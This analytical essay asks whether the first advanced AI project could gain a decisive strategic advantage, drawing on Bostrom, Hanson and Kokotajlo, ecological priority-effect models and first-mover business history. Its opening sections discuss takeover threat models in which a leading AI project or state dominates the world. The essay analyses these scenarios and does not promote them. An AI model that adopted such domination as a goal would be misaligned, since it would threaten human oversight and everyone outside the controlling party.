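# How durable is a head start? What ecology and business history suggest about a decisive advantage for the first advanced AI

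## The claim that the first advanced AI would gain a decisive advantage

A decisive strategic advantage is superiority great enough to let its holder dominate the world. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines that far surpass human minds. He argued that the first project to build such a machine might well gain this advantage, especially if the last stretch of progress went quickly.

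The question has since moved from philosophy into policy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of the widely read *Situational Awareness* (2024), that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". A commission that advises the US Congress on China later recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work people can. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis in 2025, points out that people usually debate whether racing is the best bet even if rivals react, while leaving three assumptions unstated: that AI could give a superpower this kind of advantage at all, that the United States could get it soon enough, and that it would be good if the United States did.

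### What the term covers

Bostrom's definition concerns the ability to take over. As the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), a holder might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or might try and fail through bad luck, and would still have held the advantage. The advantage also depends on how far ahead the holder is of everyone else, so no fixed level of capability confers it. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* gives the example of a technology that could have conquered the world of the year 1000 but might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, since a country that can devastate its rivals may still be unable to rule them.

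Govind Pimpale proposes a stricter test in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*. An actor has a decisive advantage only if it could, acting alone, stop everyone else from developing stronger technology than its own while it continues developing, and could plausibly muster the political will to do so. By this test, an engineered disease that killed 99% of humanity could be a decisive advantage for a terrorist group but not for a democracy. Bostrom left willingness out of his definition, which seems better for studying how durable a head start is, because whether a lead lasts and whether its holder would exploit it call for different evidence.

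The idea is older than the term. Pimpale traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress becomes rapid and self-reinforcing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, later warned that the process might take days or even hours. Bostrom had already written in 2005 about a possible end state, the "singleton", a world with a single decision-making agency at the top. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated whether one project could get far ahead of all the others. When that debate came out as a free e-book, a blogger at Econlib (2013) sided with Hanson, arguing that superintelligence, if it came, would come gradually and in many places, with no dramatic prize for the first mover.

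### The argument as a chain

The route from early arrival to domination has four links, and the conclusion needs all of them.

1. Someone is first: one project reaches sufficiently advanced AI before any other.
2. The lead persists or grows while rivals try to close it.
3. The lead becomes a capability that rivals cannot counter.
4. The holder can use that capability before rivals catch up.

Some project will almost certainly be first, since exact ties are rare. Bostrom looked at six military and space technologies of the Cold War and found that the gap between the leader and its nearest rival ranged from about one month, for putting a person in space, to about five years, for missiles that carry several separately aimed warheads. But the argument depends on having a lead when growth takes off, and the project that reaches an early milestone first may not be ahead at that point.

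Whether that lead persists depends largely on how fast knowledge spreads. Rivals copy, spy and read published work, and seeing that something is possible encourages them to try it. Bostrom accepts this but compares followers to cyclists, who are sheltered from the wind only if they stay close behind the leader. Likewise, a distant follower may be unable to use the leader's advances because the leader has moved to a very different technology. Imitation could therefore help close followers much more than distant ones, which makes the size of the initial gap matter more than one might expect.

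A large lead also does not always produce a capability that rivals cannot counter. In *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace points out that AI could be worth more than all human effort combined and still give nobody a decisive advantage, because its many copies might work for many different owners. Keeping a technology secret might not even benefit its inventor. Grace suggests that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to try to seize power, although writing could have looked like a good candidate for such an attempt.

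The last step in the argument concerns how long the advantage lasts. *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares superintelligence to nuclear weapons when only one country had them, and infers a strong incentive to use the advantage before a rival catches up. Mateusz doubts that even a large margin would be enough, because the United States failed to impose its preferred governments on much weaker opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq.

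### Months ahead and capability ahead

Saying that a lead "grows" is ambiguous, because either the head start or the capability gap could be growing. A head start is the calendar time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. A capability gap is how much better the leader's system is at a given moment.

Suppose that two developers are six months apart and that capability, on some scale where doubling makes sense, doubles every year. The leader's system is then about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If progress speeds up until capability doubles every three months, and the follower still trails by six months, the leader is two doublings ahead and its system is four times as capable. If the ratio stays at 1.4 instead, the follower is only about six weeks behind.

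Which of these happens depends on where the speed-up comes from. If each developer's own AI drives its progress, the follower goes through the same acceleration six months later, so the head start stays the same length while the capability gap widens. If the speed-up comes from discoveries open to everybody, both developers accelerate at the same time and the head start shrinks. The length of the head start and the size of the capability gap are easy to confuse. In 2021 Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of an argument published two years earlier because it rested on confusing the two.

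### Where the main positions part

Bostrom argues that whether the first project gains a decisive advantage depends mainly on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. If it takes hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the next one starts. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it side by side, perhaps without any of them getting far enough ahead. The cases in between could go either way, and Bostrom gives one in which a six-month head start is enough. In this example, the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to reach the point where the system itself does most of the work of improving itself, then three months of much faster growth. The leader, still six months ahead, finishes three months before the follower reaches the fast phase. The example assumes that the follower learns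 nothing useful from the leader along the way, which sceptics dispute.

In 2019, Kokotajlo argued from a scenario that the sceptics would recognise, in which AI resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster, with many projects and no sudden jump. Kokotajlo reasoned that a country 30 years ahead of all others during industrialisation could plausibly have taken over the world, so a lead of 0.3 to 3 years might be enough in the faster scenario. Leads of that length are fairly common in technology. Kokotajlo still defends this scaling, but in the 2021 review gave up the expectation that such a lead would tend to last.

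(Writers use "slow" in different ways here. Bostrom's slow takeoff lasts decades. Pimpale uses the word for the months or years that systems built on large language models would need, which in Bostrom's terms is a takeoff of middling speed. Two people can both expect a "slow takeoff" and disagree about nearly everything that follows.)

Hanson is less sceptical that growth could be fast than that one team would capture it. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, in order to dispute it, a restatement of his view which allows that the world economy might one day double every few months. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* (2018), Hanson says that a team could jump far ahead only if AI advances came in unusually large lumps, whereas research on innovation finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. Yudkowsky had offered AlphaGo Zero as a counterexample, because it discarded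 all human knowledge of the board game Go and then played better than its predecessors. Hanson replied that one large advance is little evidence about the general distribution, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. He proposed testing whether machine learning is exceptionally lumpy by checking whether citations to its papers are more unequal than citations in other fields, and he expected that they would not be. Citations are an indirect measure, since they track influence among researchers and may miss an advance that a company keeps to itself.

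Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in a guest contribution to Grace's post. He argues that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, because a small group that keeps an invention to itself still does further research more slowly than everyone else combined. He estimates that a team with a budget of a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One commenter objected that a project might need to overpower only a fraction of the world, such as its armies, or might steal what it could not make. Christiano answered that a 1,000-fold jump would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries, and that others could seize a rich firm's assets at least as easily as the firm could seize theirs. However, his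 estimate depends heavily on the starting budget, and by the same arithmetic a project that spends a hundred billion dollars needs only a hundredfold jump.

These writers agree on more than the labels suggest. Hanson accepts that a big enough single advance would put one team far ahead, and Bostrom accepts that a slow enough takeoff would leave several projects roughly level. Much of the dispute is about whether a leader's gains build on each other faster than they spread to rivals.

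### Why ecology and markets are a fair test

Nobody can observe the contest for superintelligence in advance, but there have been smaller contests. Grace, listing research questions for Bostrom's chapter, asked when anyone had gained a decisive advantage on a scale smaller than the world, and what such cases had in common. In *How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019), Hanson complained that people who worry about AI too often treat the history of business as irrelevant. His example was Marx and Engels's prediction that a single monopolist would come to dominate each industry. Many people found their reasoning convincing, and many still do, but Hanson writes that most scholars today do not expect even unregulated firms to become that large.

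Ecology and markets are useful for studying the middle of the chain, which concerns whether a lead lasts and whether rivals can counter it. Both fields contain many cases in which the order of arrival varied and the outcome is known. An ecologist can put the same two species into identical containers, introduce one species first in half of them and the other first in the rest, and see whether the order changes which one survives. Nobody can run that experiment on industries, but historians can compare many product categories, and they can often date each firm's entry and check who led the market decades later. Races between superpowers are closer to AI in subject, but there have been only a handful of them.

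Such cases can show how often the first arrival still leads at the end, and what kept it there or brought it down, but they cannot supply a probability for an event without precedent. Even if half of all pioneering firms kept their lead for twenty years, we could not infer that the first advanced AI would have a one-half chance of keeping its own. AI developers are not a random sample of firms, and the argument for a decisive advantage rests on a feature that ordinary firms lack, a product that does the research for its own successor. The causes of lasting leads are more applicable to AI than the frequencies are. If early species keep their position mainly where they have used up something that latecomers need, one can ask whether an AI leader could use up anything comparable.

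Business history could understate how far a leading AI developer can press its advantage, because courts and competition authorities restrain dominant firms but might not restrain a developer backed by a government. It could also overstate the leader's advantage, because firms seldom use force against each other and states might. Pimpale cites the argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states fearing a rival's decisive advantage would have strong reason to attack its AI projects before it gained one. Neither ecology nor business history offers a case of anything like control over the whole world, so neither can test whether a lead in AI could end in such control.

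### Four ways a head start can end

An early arrival can meet several fates, and "the first one won" or "the first one lost" is too coarse to describe them.

- Lasting dominance: the first arrival stays on top for as long as anyone has followed the case, and later arrivals fail or remain marginal.
- A bounded lead: the first arrival is ahead for a limited time, perhaps very profitably, and then others draw level.
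- Coexistence: early and late arrivals both persist, not necessarily in equal shares.
- Displacement: a later arrival replaces an established competitor.

A bounded lead is temporary and can give way to coexistence or displacement. How durable a lead seems also depends on the period studied, since a firm that looks permanently dominant after ten years may be gone after thirty.

None of the four outcomes alone settles whether the first advanced AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage. Lasting dominance falls short of one if the dominant party cannot coerce the others, and a firm with most of its market usually cannot. A bounded lead might be enough if the leader could do something irreversible before the others caught up. Coexistence is the hardest outcome to reconcile with the claim, if the survivors are independent of one another and don't survive only because the strongest allows it.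 Displacement counts against an advantage for the first arrival but not against dominance in general, because the newcomer may end up more dominant than the pioneer ever was.

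## Ecological theory: when arriving first decides the winner

The simplest mathematical model of two competing species, which Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra developed in the 1920s and 1930s, can produce lasting dominance, coexistence or displacement. The outcome depends on how strongly the species limit each other's growth, and in many cases it makes no difference which arrived first. Ecologists call it a priority effect when the order or timing of arrival changes how species affect one another or which of them persist.

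### Whether a newcomer can grow

Song, Rohr and colleagues (2020), in *Disentangling the effects of external perturbations on coexistence and priority effects*, write the model with one equation for each species:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − α₁₁N₁ − α₁₂N₂)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − α₂₂N₂ − α₂₁N₁)

N₁ is the number of individuals of species 1, and dN₁/dt is how fast that number changes. r₁ is the growth rate per individual in an empty habitat, and the bracket is the fraction of that rate that remains as the habitat fills. Each individual of species 1 lowers the fraction by α₁₁, and each individual of species 2 lowers it by α₁₂. The first subscript of each α marks the species being harmed, and the second marks the species causing the harm.

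Let species 1 arrive first and have the habitat to itself. It grows until its bracket reaches zero, at N₁ = 1/α₁₁. Then a few individuals of species 2 turn up, too few to affect the resident or each other. Each of them adds to its population at the rate

r₂(1 − α₂₁/α₁₁)

This is negative, and the newcomers dwindle, if α₂₁ is greater than α₁₁, meaning that species 1 limits species 2 more than it limits itself. Likewise, an established population of species 2 keeps out species 1 if α₁₂ is greater than α₂₂. Arrival order decides the winner only when both inequalities hold, so that each species limits the other more than it limits itself. If only one holds, one species can both resist invasion and invade, so it wins whether it arrives first or second.

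Members of a common species mostly meet their own kind. If they compete less harshly with each other than with other species, being common is an advantage that grows as the species becomes more common, which ecologists call positive frequency dependence. If they compete more harshly with each other, a common species suffers most from its own crowding and leaves room for rare ones.

The comparison works only because these α are relative to each species' own growth rate. Song and colleagues warn that confusing them with absolute effects leads to apparent contradictions. Suppose that species 2 grows twice as fast as species 1 in an empty habitat. An established population of species 1 could reduce the newcomers' growth rate by one and a half times as much as its own, and the newcomers could still invade because their growth rate was twice as high to begin with.

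### Three contests

With α₁₁ = α₂₂ = 1, either species living alone settles at a population of 1, which represents a full habitat. The outcome then depends only on how strongly each species affects the other.

| α₁₂ (harm to species 1) | α₂₁ (harm to species 2) | Species 2, rare, meets species 1 | Species 1, rare, meets species 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.5 | shrinks at 0.5r | shrinks at 0.5r | whichever came first wins |
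| 1.5 | 0.8 | grows at 0.2r | shrinks at 0.5r | species 2 wins in either order |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | grows at 0.5r | grows at 0.5r | both persist |

With both effects at 1.5, neither species can invade a habitat that the other has filled. If their growth rates are also equal, the more numerous species steadily increases its share of the total. Any head start, however short, is then enough to win if both species arrive in equal numbers. But the head start helps only by giving the first species time to multiply, so a latecomer would win if it arrived in greater numbers than the resident had reached.

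When α₂₁ falls to 0.8, species 1 gains no permanent advantage from arriving first. Species 2 grows even when rare and eventually replaces it. The replacement is slow because species 2 starts out growing at only 0.2r, so it takes five times as long to double as it would in an empty habitat. Someone who stopped watching early could easily mistake this temporary lead for a lasting one.

When both effects are 0.5, each species can enter a habitat that the other has filled, and each settles at two-thirds of the population it would reach alone. The order of arrival affects how the populations develop but doesn't change their final sizes.

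A fourth contest shows why the length of the head start can matter as well as the order of arrival. Here α₁₂ stays at 1.5 and α₂₁ is 1.2, so species 2 is the stronger competitor but still can't invade when rare. With equal growth rates, the ratio of N₁ to N₂ changes at a proportional rate of r(0.2N₁ − 0.5N₂), so it rises only while species 1 outnumbers species 2 by more than 2.5 to 1. If both species arrive in the same small numbers, species 1 needs enough time alone to multiply its population by 2.5, or about 1.3 doublings. With less time, it loses despite arriving first. *Bridging theory and experiments of priority effects* (Zou and Rudolf, 2023) points out that experiments comparing only "early" with "late" arrival can miss a priority effect because the early species may not have had time to build a large enough majority.

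### How much better a rival has to be

Ecologists usually restate these conditions with two quantities, the niche overlap ρ and the fitness ratio f:

ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁ / α₁₁α₂₂)

f = √(α₁₁α₁₂ / α₂₂α₂₁)

Niche overlap, ρ, compares how strongly the species limit each other with how strongly they limit themselves. The fitness ratio, f, measures how much better a competitor species 2 is than species 1, and is 1 when they are equal. Multiplying ρ by f gives α₁₂/α₂₂, and dividing ρ by f gives α₂₁/α₁₁, the same two comparisons that decided whether a newcomer could grow. So if ρ is above 1, the first arrival wins when f lies between 1/ρ and ρ. If ρ is below 1, the species coexist when f lies between ρ and 1/ρ. Otherwise, the fitter species wins regardless of which arrives first.

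A head start therefore protects a resident only against rivals that are less than ρ times as fit. In the contest with both effects at 1.5, ρ is 1.5, so a resident could hold off a rival up to 50% fitter. In the contest that species 2 always wins, ρ is about 1.1, so species 1 could hold off a rival up to about 10% fitter, but species 2 is about 37% fitter. Species 1 therefore loses even when it arrives first, although the two species limit each other more than themselves on average. For a lead in AI, the corresponding question is how strongly the leader's position holds followers back, compared with how much better a follower's system might be.

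Grainger, Letten and colleagues (2019), in *Applying modern coexistence theory to priority effects*, reviewed earlier tests of the theory and found that an average of 17% of species interactions had a niche overlap above 1, which they describe as a destabilising difference. Arrival order decides the winner in at most that share of interactions, because in some of those pairs one species will be fit enough to win even if it arrives second. The earlier researchers were studying coexistence and usually excluded such pairs from further analysis, so they had rarely applied the theory to the cases where a head start would matter.

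It also applies strictly to only two species. Song and colleagues note that these definitions of niche overlap and fitness do not carry over to larger communities, where species also affect one another indirectly. A third species can let in a competitor that the resident would have kept out on its own. In the fourth contest, for example, species 1 keeps out a rare species 2 because α₂₁ is 1.2. But if a third species has since reduced species 1 to two-thirds of its former level, species 2 grows at 0.2r when it arrives, provided that the third species does not compete with it.

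### How early arrivals keep others out

The α values measure how strongly one species suppresses another, but not how it does so. Ecologists distinguish two mechanisms. In niche preemption, an early species uses up the resources or space that a later one needs, as when the first invertebrates to settle on a rocky shore cover the limited surface. In niche modification, an early species changes the environment, which affects which later species can live there. For example, *Wide-ranging consequences of priority effects governed by an overarching factor* describes a bacterium that makes flower nectar more acidic and so suppresses a yeast that arrives later.

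A species that uses up a resource makes the habitat harder for any newcomer, but a better competitor may manage on what is left and then deplete it further, so depletion alone does not make arrival order decisive. Grainger and colleagues point out that positive frequency dependence requires more than depletion. It can arise when each species draws down most heavily the resource that most limits its competitor, or when each changes its surroundings in a way that helps itself and harms the other.

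*A framework for priority effects* (Fukami, Mordecai and Ostling, 2016) relates the two mechanisms to the size of the fitness difference between species. Preemption matters most between species with similar needs and similar performance, because when neither is much fitter, even a slight advantage from being more common lets the first arrival keep the site. The paper suggests that dry soil might create this situation among plants by leaving all species about equally weak. Modification, if strong enough, can protect a resident even from a considerably fitter rival. In the paper's example, fire-adapted plants drop dry litter that helps fires spread, while fire-sensitive plants keep the ground moist and suppress fires, so each group maintains the conditions that favor it. Fukami and colleagues expect communities to be hardest to shift where the fitness difference is small and self-reinforcement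 is strong.

Modifying a site can also work against the species that does it, by helping later arrivals. Stroud, Delory and colleagues, in *Priority effects transcend scales and disciplines in biology* (2024), describe desert shrubs whose shade lets more drought-sensitive plants grow beneath them, and early soil bacteria whose nitrogen benefits whatever arrives next. An early species helps its successors on balance when its improvements to the site outweigh the resources it takes. Ecologists have mostly studied early arrivals that inhibit later ones, and nobody yet knows how common or how strong the helpful effects are in nature.

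Whether either mechanism can operate depends on circumstances beyond the two species. In a 2015 review, *Historical contingency in community assembly*, Tadashi Fukami gives two conditions for arrival order to affect a community. First, the regional species pool, meaning all the species that could reach the site, must contain species that can together produce priority effects. If one species in the pool beats all the others even when they are established first, it will dominate the site whenever it arrives. Second, local population dynamics must be fast enough for an early species to preempt or modify the site before others arrive.

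Urban and De Meester (2009), in *Community monopolization*, describe this speed condition by comparing how long the first species takes to colonise a patch and monopolise its resources with how long its competitors take to reach it. The length of a head start in calendar time predicts very little on its own, because a month covers many generations of bacteria but may be too short for a tree seedling to shade anything.

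### Advantages in numbers and advantages in traits

In the contests above, arriving early changed only how many individuals each species had, and α stayed the same whatever the order of arrival. Zou and Rudolf, who reviewed 268 experiments, argue that much of nature works differently. A dragonfly larva that hatches early is larger when the late ones hatch, and can eat them. Reef fish become more aggressive towards fish that arrive after them. In these cases early arrival changes the traits of individuals, and therefore how strongly each one affects its rivals, even if the two species are equally numerous.

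When a priority effect comes from numbers alone, the α do not change, so the possible end points are the same whichever species arrives first. Arrival order can only affect which end point the community reaches. For order to matter, at least two end points must therefore be stable, meaning that the community returns to them after a small disturbance. Ecologists call these alternative stable states. In the two-species model, they are a habitat full of species 1 and a habitat full of species 2.

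If early arrival changes the α values, the stable states themselves change. For the pair that coexisted with both effects at 0.5, arriving early might let individuals of species 1 grow large enough to raise α₂₁ to 1.2. Species 2 would then shrink when rare, while species 1 would still grow when rare, so species 1 would win from any starting numbers. The order of arrival would have changed the outcome from coexistence to exclusion, even though each order leads to only one stable state. A smaller change in the α values might only alter the proportions in which the two species coexist.

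This classification is separate from the one between preemption and modification, because a species can preempt a space through either its traits or its numbers. A reef fish that defends a nesting site has preempted it through changed behaviour. Zou and Rudolf contrast this with the bacteria that live on *Hydra*, a small freshwater animal, where one strain preempts the space simply by being more abundant at the start. The acid-producing bacteria in nectar benefit from both traits and numbers. Their acid changes the yeast's traits by reducing its ability to grow, and over a longer period it also helps the bacteria multiply, which gives them an advantage in numbers.

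The two advantages can also favor different species. Zou and Rudolf simulated two species that compete for one resource in an annual cycle. When the timing of emergence did not affect how fast individuals fed, a species that established itself several years ahead won, whichever emerged first within each year. When emerging earlier in the year allowed faster feeding, a species with a lead of several years could still lose, despite its accumulated numbers, to a rival that emerged earlier each year.

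A large enough influx of competitors can displace an established species whose advantage is in numbers, but displacing one whose advantage is in traits may require a change in timing. Zou and Rudolf draw this conclusion for habitat restoration, which may require changing the proportions of species in one place and the order of planting in another.

Requiring alternative stable states also sets a demanding standard for whether arrival order matters. Under the strict mathematical definition, there is no priority effect if two communities eventually converge, however long that takes. Stroud and colleagues think this definition is convenient for analysis but has little practical relevance, because disturbances such as fires and storms send most communities back to an earlier stage before they reach a stable state. An older rule required a difference to outlast at least one complete turnover of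 individuals, a standard that few experiments on plants and other long-lived organisms meet. A temporary effect of arrival order can still have lasting consequences if it changes the soil or leaves the community in a different condition when the climate shifts.

### Early arrivals that adapt

According to the monopolization hypothesis, evolution often strengthens the first arrival's position. An early species adapts to local conditions while it has the site to itself, so later arrivals face a resident that is both numerous and better suited to the place than they are. Stroud and colleagues consider this most likely when latecomers are poorly adapted or spread slowly, since the resident then has more time to adapt.

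Urban and De Meester tested the idea in a simulation with two species that began as equals. Each lived in its own patch, and a third patch with different conditions stood empty. One species reached the empty patch up to 200 time steps before the other, in runs of 5,000 steps. Without evolution, the first arrival usually came to dominate, but the effect was weak and the later species sometimes won by chance. When both species could evolve, a lead of only five to ten steps was enough for the first arrival to dominate, because it used the lead to adapt to the patch.

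That result depends on the two species being equally able to adapt. When only one could evolve, it won at every arrival time tested, even when it came late. A resident that could not evolve stayed poorly suited to the patch and never used all its resources, so the newcomer could survive until useful mutations appeared. In *Gene Networks and Metacommunities*, another simulation, the first arrival's population grew quickly and was considerably larger than its competitor's for a while, but the later species overtook it by adapting more slowly and more accurately. Evolution thus amplifies a head start when the species adapt equally well, but can cancel it when the later one adapts better.

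A species that takes over a new habitat can also lose its original one. In Urban and De Meester's simulation, when many individuals moved between patches, the species that won the new patch kept sending offspring back to its original patch that were poorly suited to conditions there. Its original population became less well adapted, and the other species replaced it. In separate runs, dispersal ability determined which species arrived first. Arriving early helped the better disperser only up to a point. Very high dispersal prevented it from adapting to the new patch at all, and the slower species then took over that patch.

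### Different winners in different places

Most landscapes consist of many sites, and different species can reach different sites first by chance. If the first arrivals then hold their sites, each species dominates only part of the region, and all of them persist. This local dominance falls well short of a decisive strategic advantage.

Such a patchwork is not stable by default. *Eco-Evolutionary Buffering* (Wittmann and Fukami, 2018) explains that species tend to reach empty sites in proportion to how common they are in the region. The more common species therefore reaches more of the new sites first, which makes it more common still. Earlier theoretical work concluded that this process can eventually eliminate all but one species. A steady supply of immigrants from outside the region would prevent this, but at a large enough scale there is nowhere outside for them to come from. Refuges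 would also prevent it if they suited the rarer species so well that it won there regardless of arrival order and could keep sending out colonists.

Wittmann and Fukami propose another safeguard, in which a species becomes more vulnerable as it becomes dominant. Their model has many small patches and two species that harm each other, for example with toxins. Within each species, some individuals resist the other's attacks, but resistance slightly reduces their fitness. Once a species becomes common across the region, most of its members never meet the other species, so resistance reduces their fitness without protecting them, and the species gradually loses it. The rare species can then recover because the common one no longer resists its attacks.

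Suppose that resistance lowers an individual's fitness by 0.05 from a baseline of 1, and that living entirely among enemies would lower a sensitive individual's fitness by 0.5 and a resistant one's by a further 0.01. If one resistant newcomer joins five sensitive residents to make a patch of six, its fitness is about 0.94, after the losses from resistance and from its neighbours. Each resident has a single enemy in the patch, so it loses a sixth of 0.5, which leaves about 0.92. The newcomer is fitter, so its kind spreads. In a patch of twelve, the newcomer does half as much harm to each resident, the residents' fitness rises to about 0.96, and the newcomer fails. With these values, the rare species can invade patches of up to eight individuals.

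The safeguard therefore needs small patches and resistance that is effective and has few drawbacks. It also works better when few individuals move between patches, which makes it more likely that the locally more common species still has the advantage within each patch. Wittmann and Fukami found that regional coexistence required only that the regionally rare species be slightly more likely to take a patch from the common one than the reverse.

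In other models, one species takes over the whole landscape, an outcome known as global monopolization. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks and the Maintenance of Metacommunity Diversity in a Changing Environment* reports it at some speeds of environmental change and notes that earlier researchers had found it too. In one of those earlier models, it occurred only when high dispersal was combined with high mutation rates, which let a single species reach every site and adapt to it. Urban and De Meester found it under a wider range of conditions, in a model where some of the habitat started out empty and a species could still be the first to arrive there.

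## Economic theory: what helps and hurts the first firm in a market

The first firm to sell in a new product category, which economists call a market pioneer or first mover, has the market to itself for a while, much as an early species has an empty habitat. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) reviewed the case that this time alone gives the pioneer a lasting advantage. It traced such advantages to three sources: proprietary technology, scarce resources that the pioneer takes first, and costs that customers face if they change supplier. Ten years later, Montgomery and Lieberman added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it.

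In a later survey, *First-mover/pioneer strategies*, Lieberman and Montgomery recommend suspicion of any claim of first-mover advantage that doesn't specify the mechanism behind it. Lieberman helped make the idea famous, but UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* describes him as arguably the field's loudest sceptic.

### Four sources of advantage

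Proprietary technology helps a pioneer as long as rivals cannot copy it. A chemical company that finds a cheaper way to make a dye can undercut its rivals until its patent expires or its secret gets out. It may also improve with practice, so that the company that has made the most dye makes it most cheaply. But these advantages weaken as knowledge of the process spreads. Lieberman found in 1989 that this spread had let followers enter 39 chemical industries late, despite strong learning effects.

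A pioneer can also take something scarce before anyone else wants it. The first supermarket in a small town can build on the only good site, which is essentially niche preemption. The most valuable position may be in customers' minds. Beefeater was the first premium gin in the United States and Gordon's was the pioneer in Britain, so each had the favoured position in the country where it came first. Researchers found that the early discount grocery chains in Trondheim, Norway, kept an advantage even though the shops were essentially alike.

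Switching costs are what a customer loses or must pay to change supplier. If changing software would require an office to spend $500 per employee on retraining, a rival's product must be at least $500 per employee better or cheaper to win the office over. Some sellers create these costs on purpose, as airlines do with frequent-flyer programmes. However, switching costs only help a pioneer keep the customers it already has. A follower can compete on equal terms for people who have not yet bought anything, and nearly all potential customers are in that group early in a market's life.

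*Path Dependence* illustrates network effects with railways, which gain more from a track gauge when more of the lines they connect with use it. The pioneer has the first chance to build a large network, but this helps it against followers only if their products cannot join that network. A new railway that adopts the pioneer's gauge benefits from all the existing track.

A pioneer may do well for reasons other than its timing. Firms with unusual skills may be more likely to go first, and might have succeeded even if they had gone second. Lieberman and Montgomery warn that the effects of skill and timing are hard to separate.

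### What followers gain by waiting

Followers can free-ride on the pioneer's spending. The pioneer has to teach customers what a new product is for and find out which designs fail, and a follower gets much of this for nothing. Economists call it a spillover when knowledge passes from a leader to its rivals without full payment. This happens through employees who change jobs, publications, and rivals who take the product apart. The economist Edwin Mansfield found in 1981 that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65% of what it had cost the pioneer, and that they duplicated 60% of them within four years. A follower that waits until the industry has settled on a standard design also avoids paying for the experiments that led to it.

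A shift in technology or demand can make the pioneer's advantage irrelevant. Docutel pioneered automatic teller machines, but computer systems replaced its machines when banks began to need electronic funds transfers. Such shifts are hard to foresee because the replacement often develops while sales of the original are still growing quickly. Lieberman and Montgomery cite American Viscose, a rayon maker that failed to recognise polyester's potential.

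Established firms may also respond slowly to a shift they see coming, a problem known as incumbent inertia. A company with a new rayon factory would lose much of what it had spent if it changed to polyester, while a newcomer has no factory to write off. Managers may hesitate to launch products that would take sales from their existing ones, or may be unable to change the organisation's habits.

A pioneer can also launch a product before the things it depends on are available. Some makers of machines for printing computer chips were the first to move to a new generation of equipment and failed because other suppliers' masks and light-sensitive coatings were not ready. Lieberman and Montgomery think these benefits to followers often outweigh the pioneer's advantages.

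### Arthur's random walk

In 1890 the economist Alfred Marshall suggested that, among firms whose costs fall as they grow, whichever first got a good start would take the whole market, but he could not say which firm that would be. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) approaches this problem by treating a market's growth as a series of chance events. An earlier version, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), sets out the mathematics.

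Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose whichever suits them better at that moment, and keep it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but an observer cannot predict their order of arrival. Each adoption makes a technology more valuable to the next buyer (increasing returns), perhaps because it adds to a network or because experience improves the design.

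For a buyer who naturally prefers A, the two options are worth

A: a + r·n_A

B: b + r·n_B

Here a and b are the values of A and B before anyone has adopted either technology, n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, and r is the value each adopter adds. This buyer abandons A once B's lead, n_B − n_A, exceeds (a − b)/r. If a − b is 10 units and each adopter adds 1, the buyer switches when B leads by about 10 adopters. Suppose buyers who prefer B are equally attached to it.

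While the gap is smaller than 10, each buyer follows their own taste, so A's lead is equally likely to rise or fall by one. If A gets 10 ahead, even buyers who prefer B choose A, so A's lead can only grow and the market has locked in. The same happens for B if it gets 10 ahead.

The chance that A wins from a lead of d is the average of its chances from d + 1 and d − 1, since the next buyer is equally likely to be of either kind. It is zero at −10 and one at +10, and the only way to satisfy all these conditions is a straight line between them:

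P(A wins) = (10 + d)/20

If the two technologies start equal, each has a 50% chance of winning the market. A head start of five adopters puts A halfway to locking in the market and raises its chance to 75%, so it still loses one time in four. In the ecological contests with fixed effects and no chance events, by contrast, a long enough head start guaranteed the win.

The value of a head start depends on its size relative to the lead at which buyers switch. If each adopter added 2 units of value instead of 1, buyers would switch at a lead of 5, and the same five adopters would decide the market. If each added only 0.1, they would switch at a lead of 100, and A's chance of winning would be 52.5%. Buyers' loyalty also matters. If fans of B switched once A led by 5, while fans of A held out until B led by 15, A would have a 75% chance of winning with no head start.

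Without increasing returns, an early lead in market share does not last. If adoption does not affect a technology's value, each buyer follows their own taste and the market tends towards an even split. A head start of five adopters remains, but among 10,000 it shifts A's share by only 0.025 percentage points. If returns diminish, because each adoption makes the next less attractive, buyers of both kinds choose whichever technology is behind once the gap is large enough. Arthur gives the example of hydroelectric power, which becomes more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Even increasing returns may not produce a single winner if the benefits of experience eventually level off, since buyers may then return to their own tastes.

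The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose all buyers are alike, technology A is worth 10 units plus 1 for each adopter, and technology B is worth 8 plus 3 for each adopter. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second buyer, and later buyers choose it for the same reason. After 20 purchases, A is worth 30 to the next buyer, but B would have been worth 68 if everyone had chosen it. A small subsidy for B would not help by then, because B is still worth only 8 to the next buyer.

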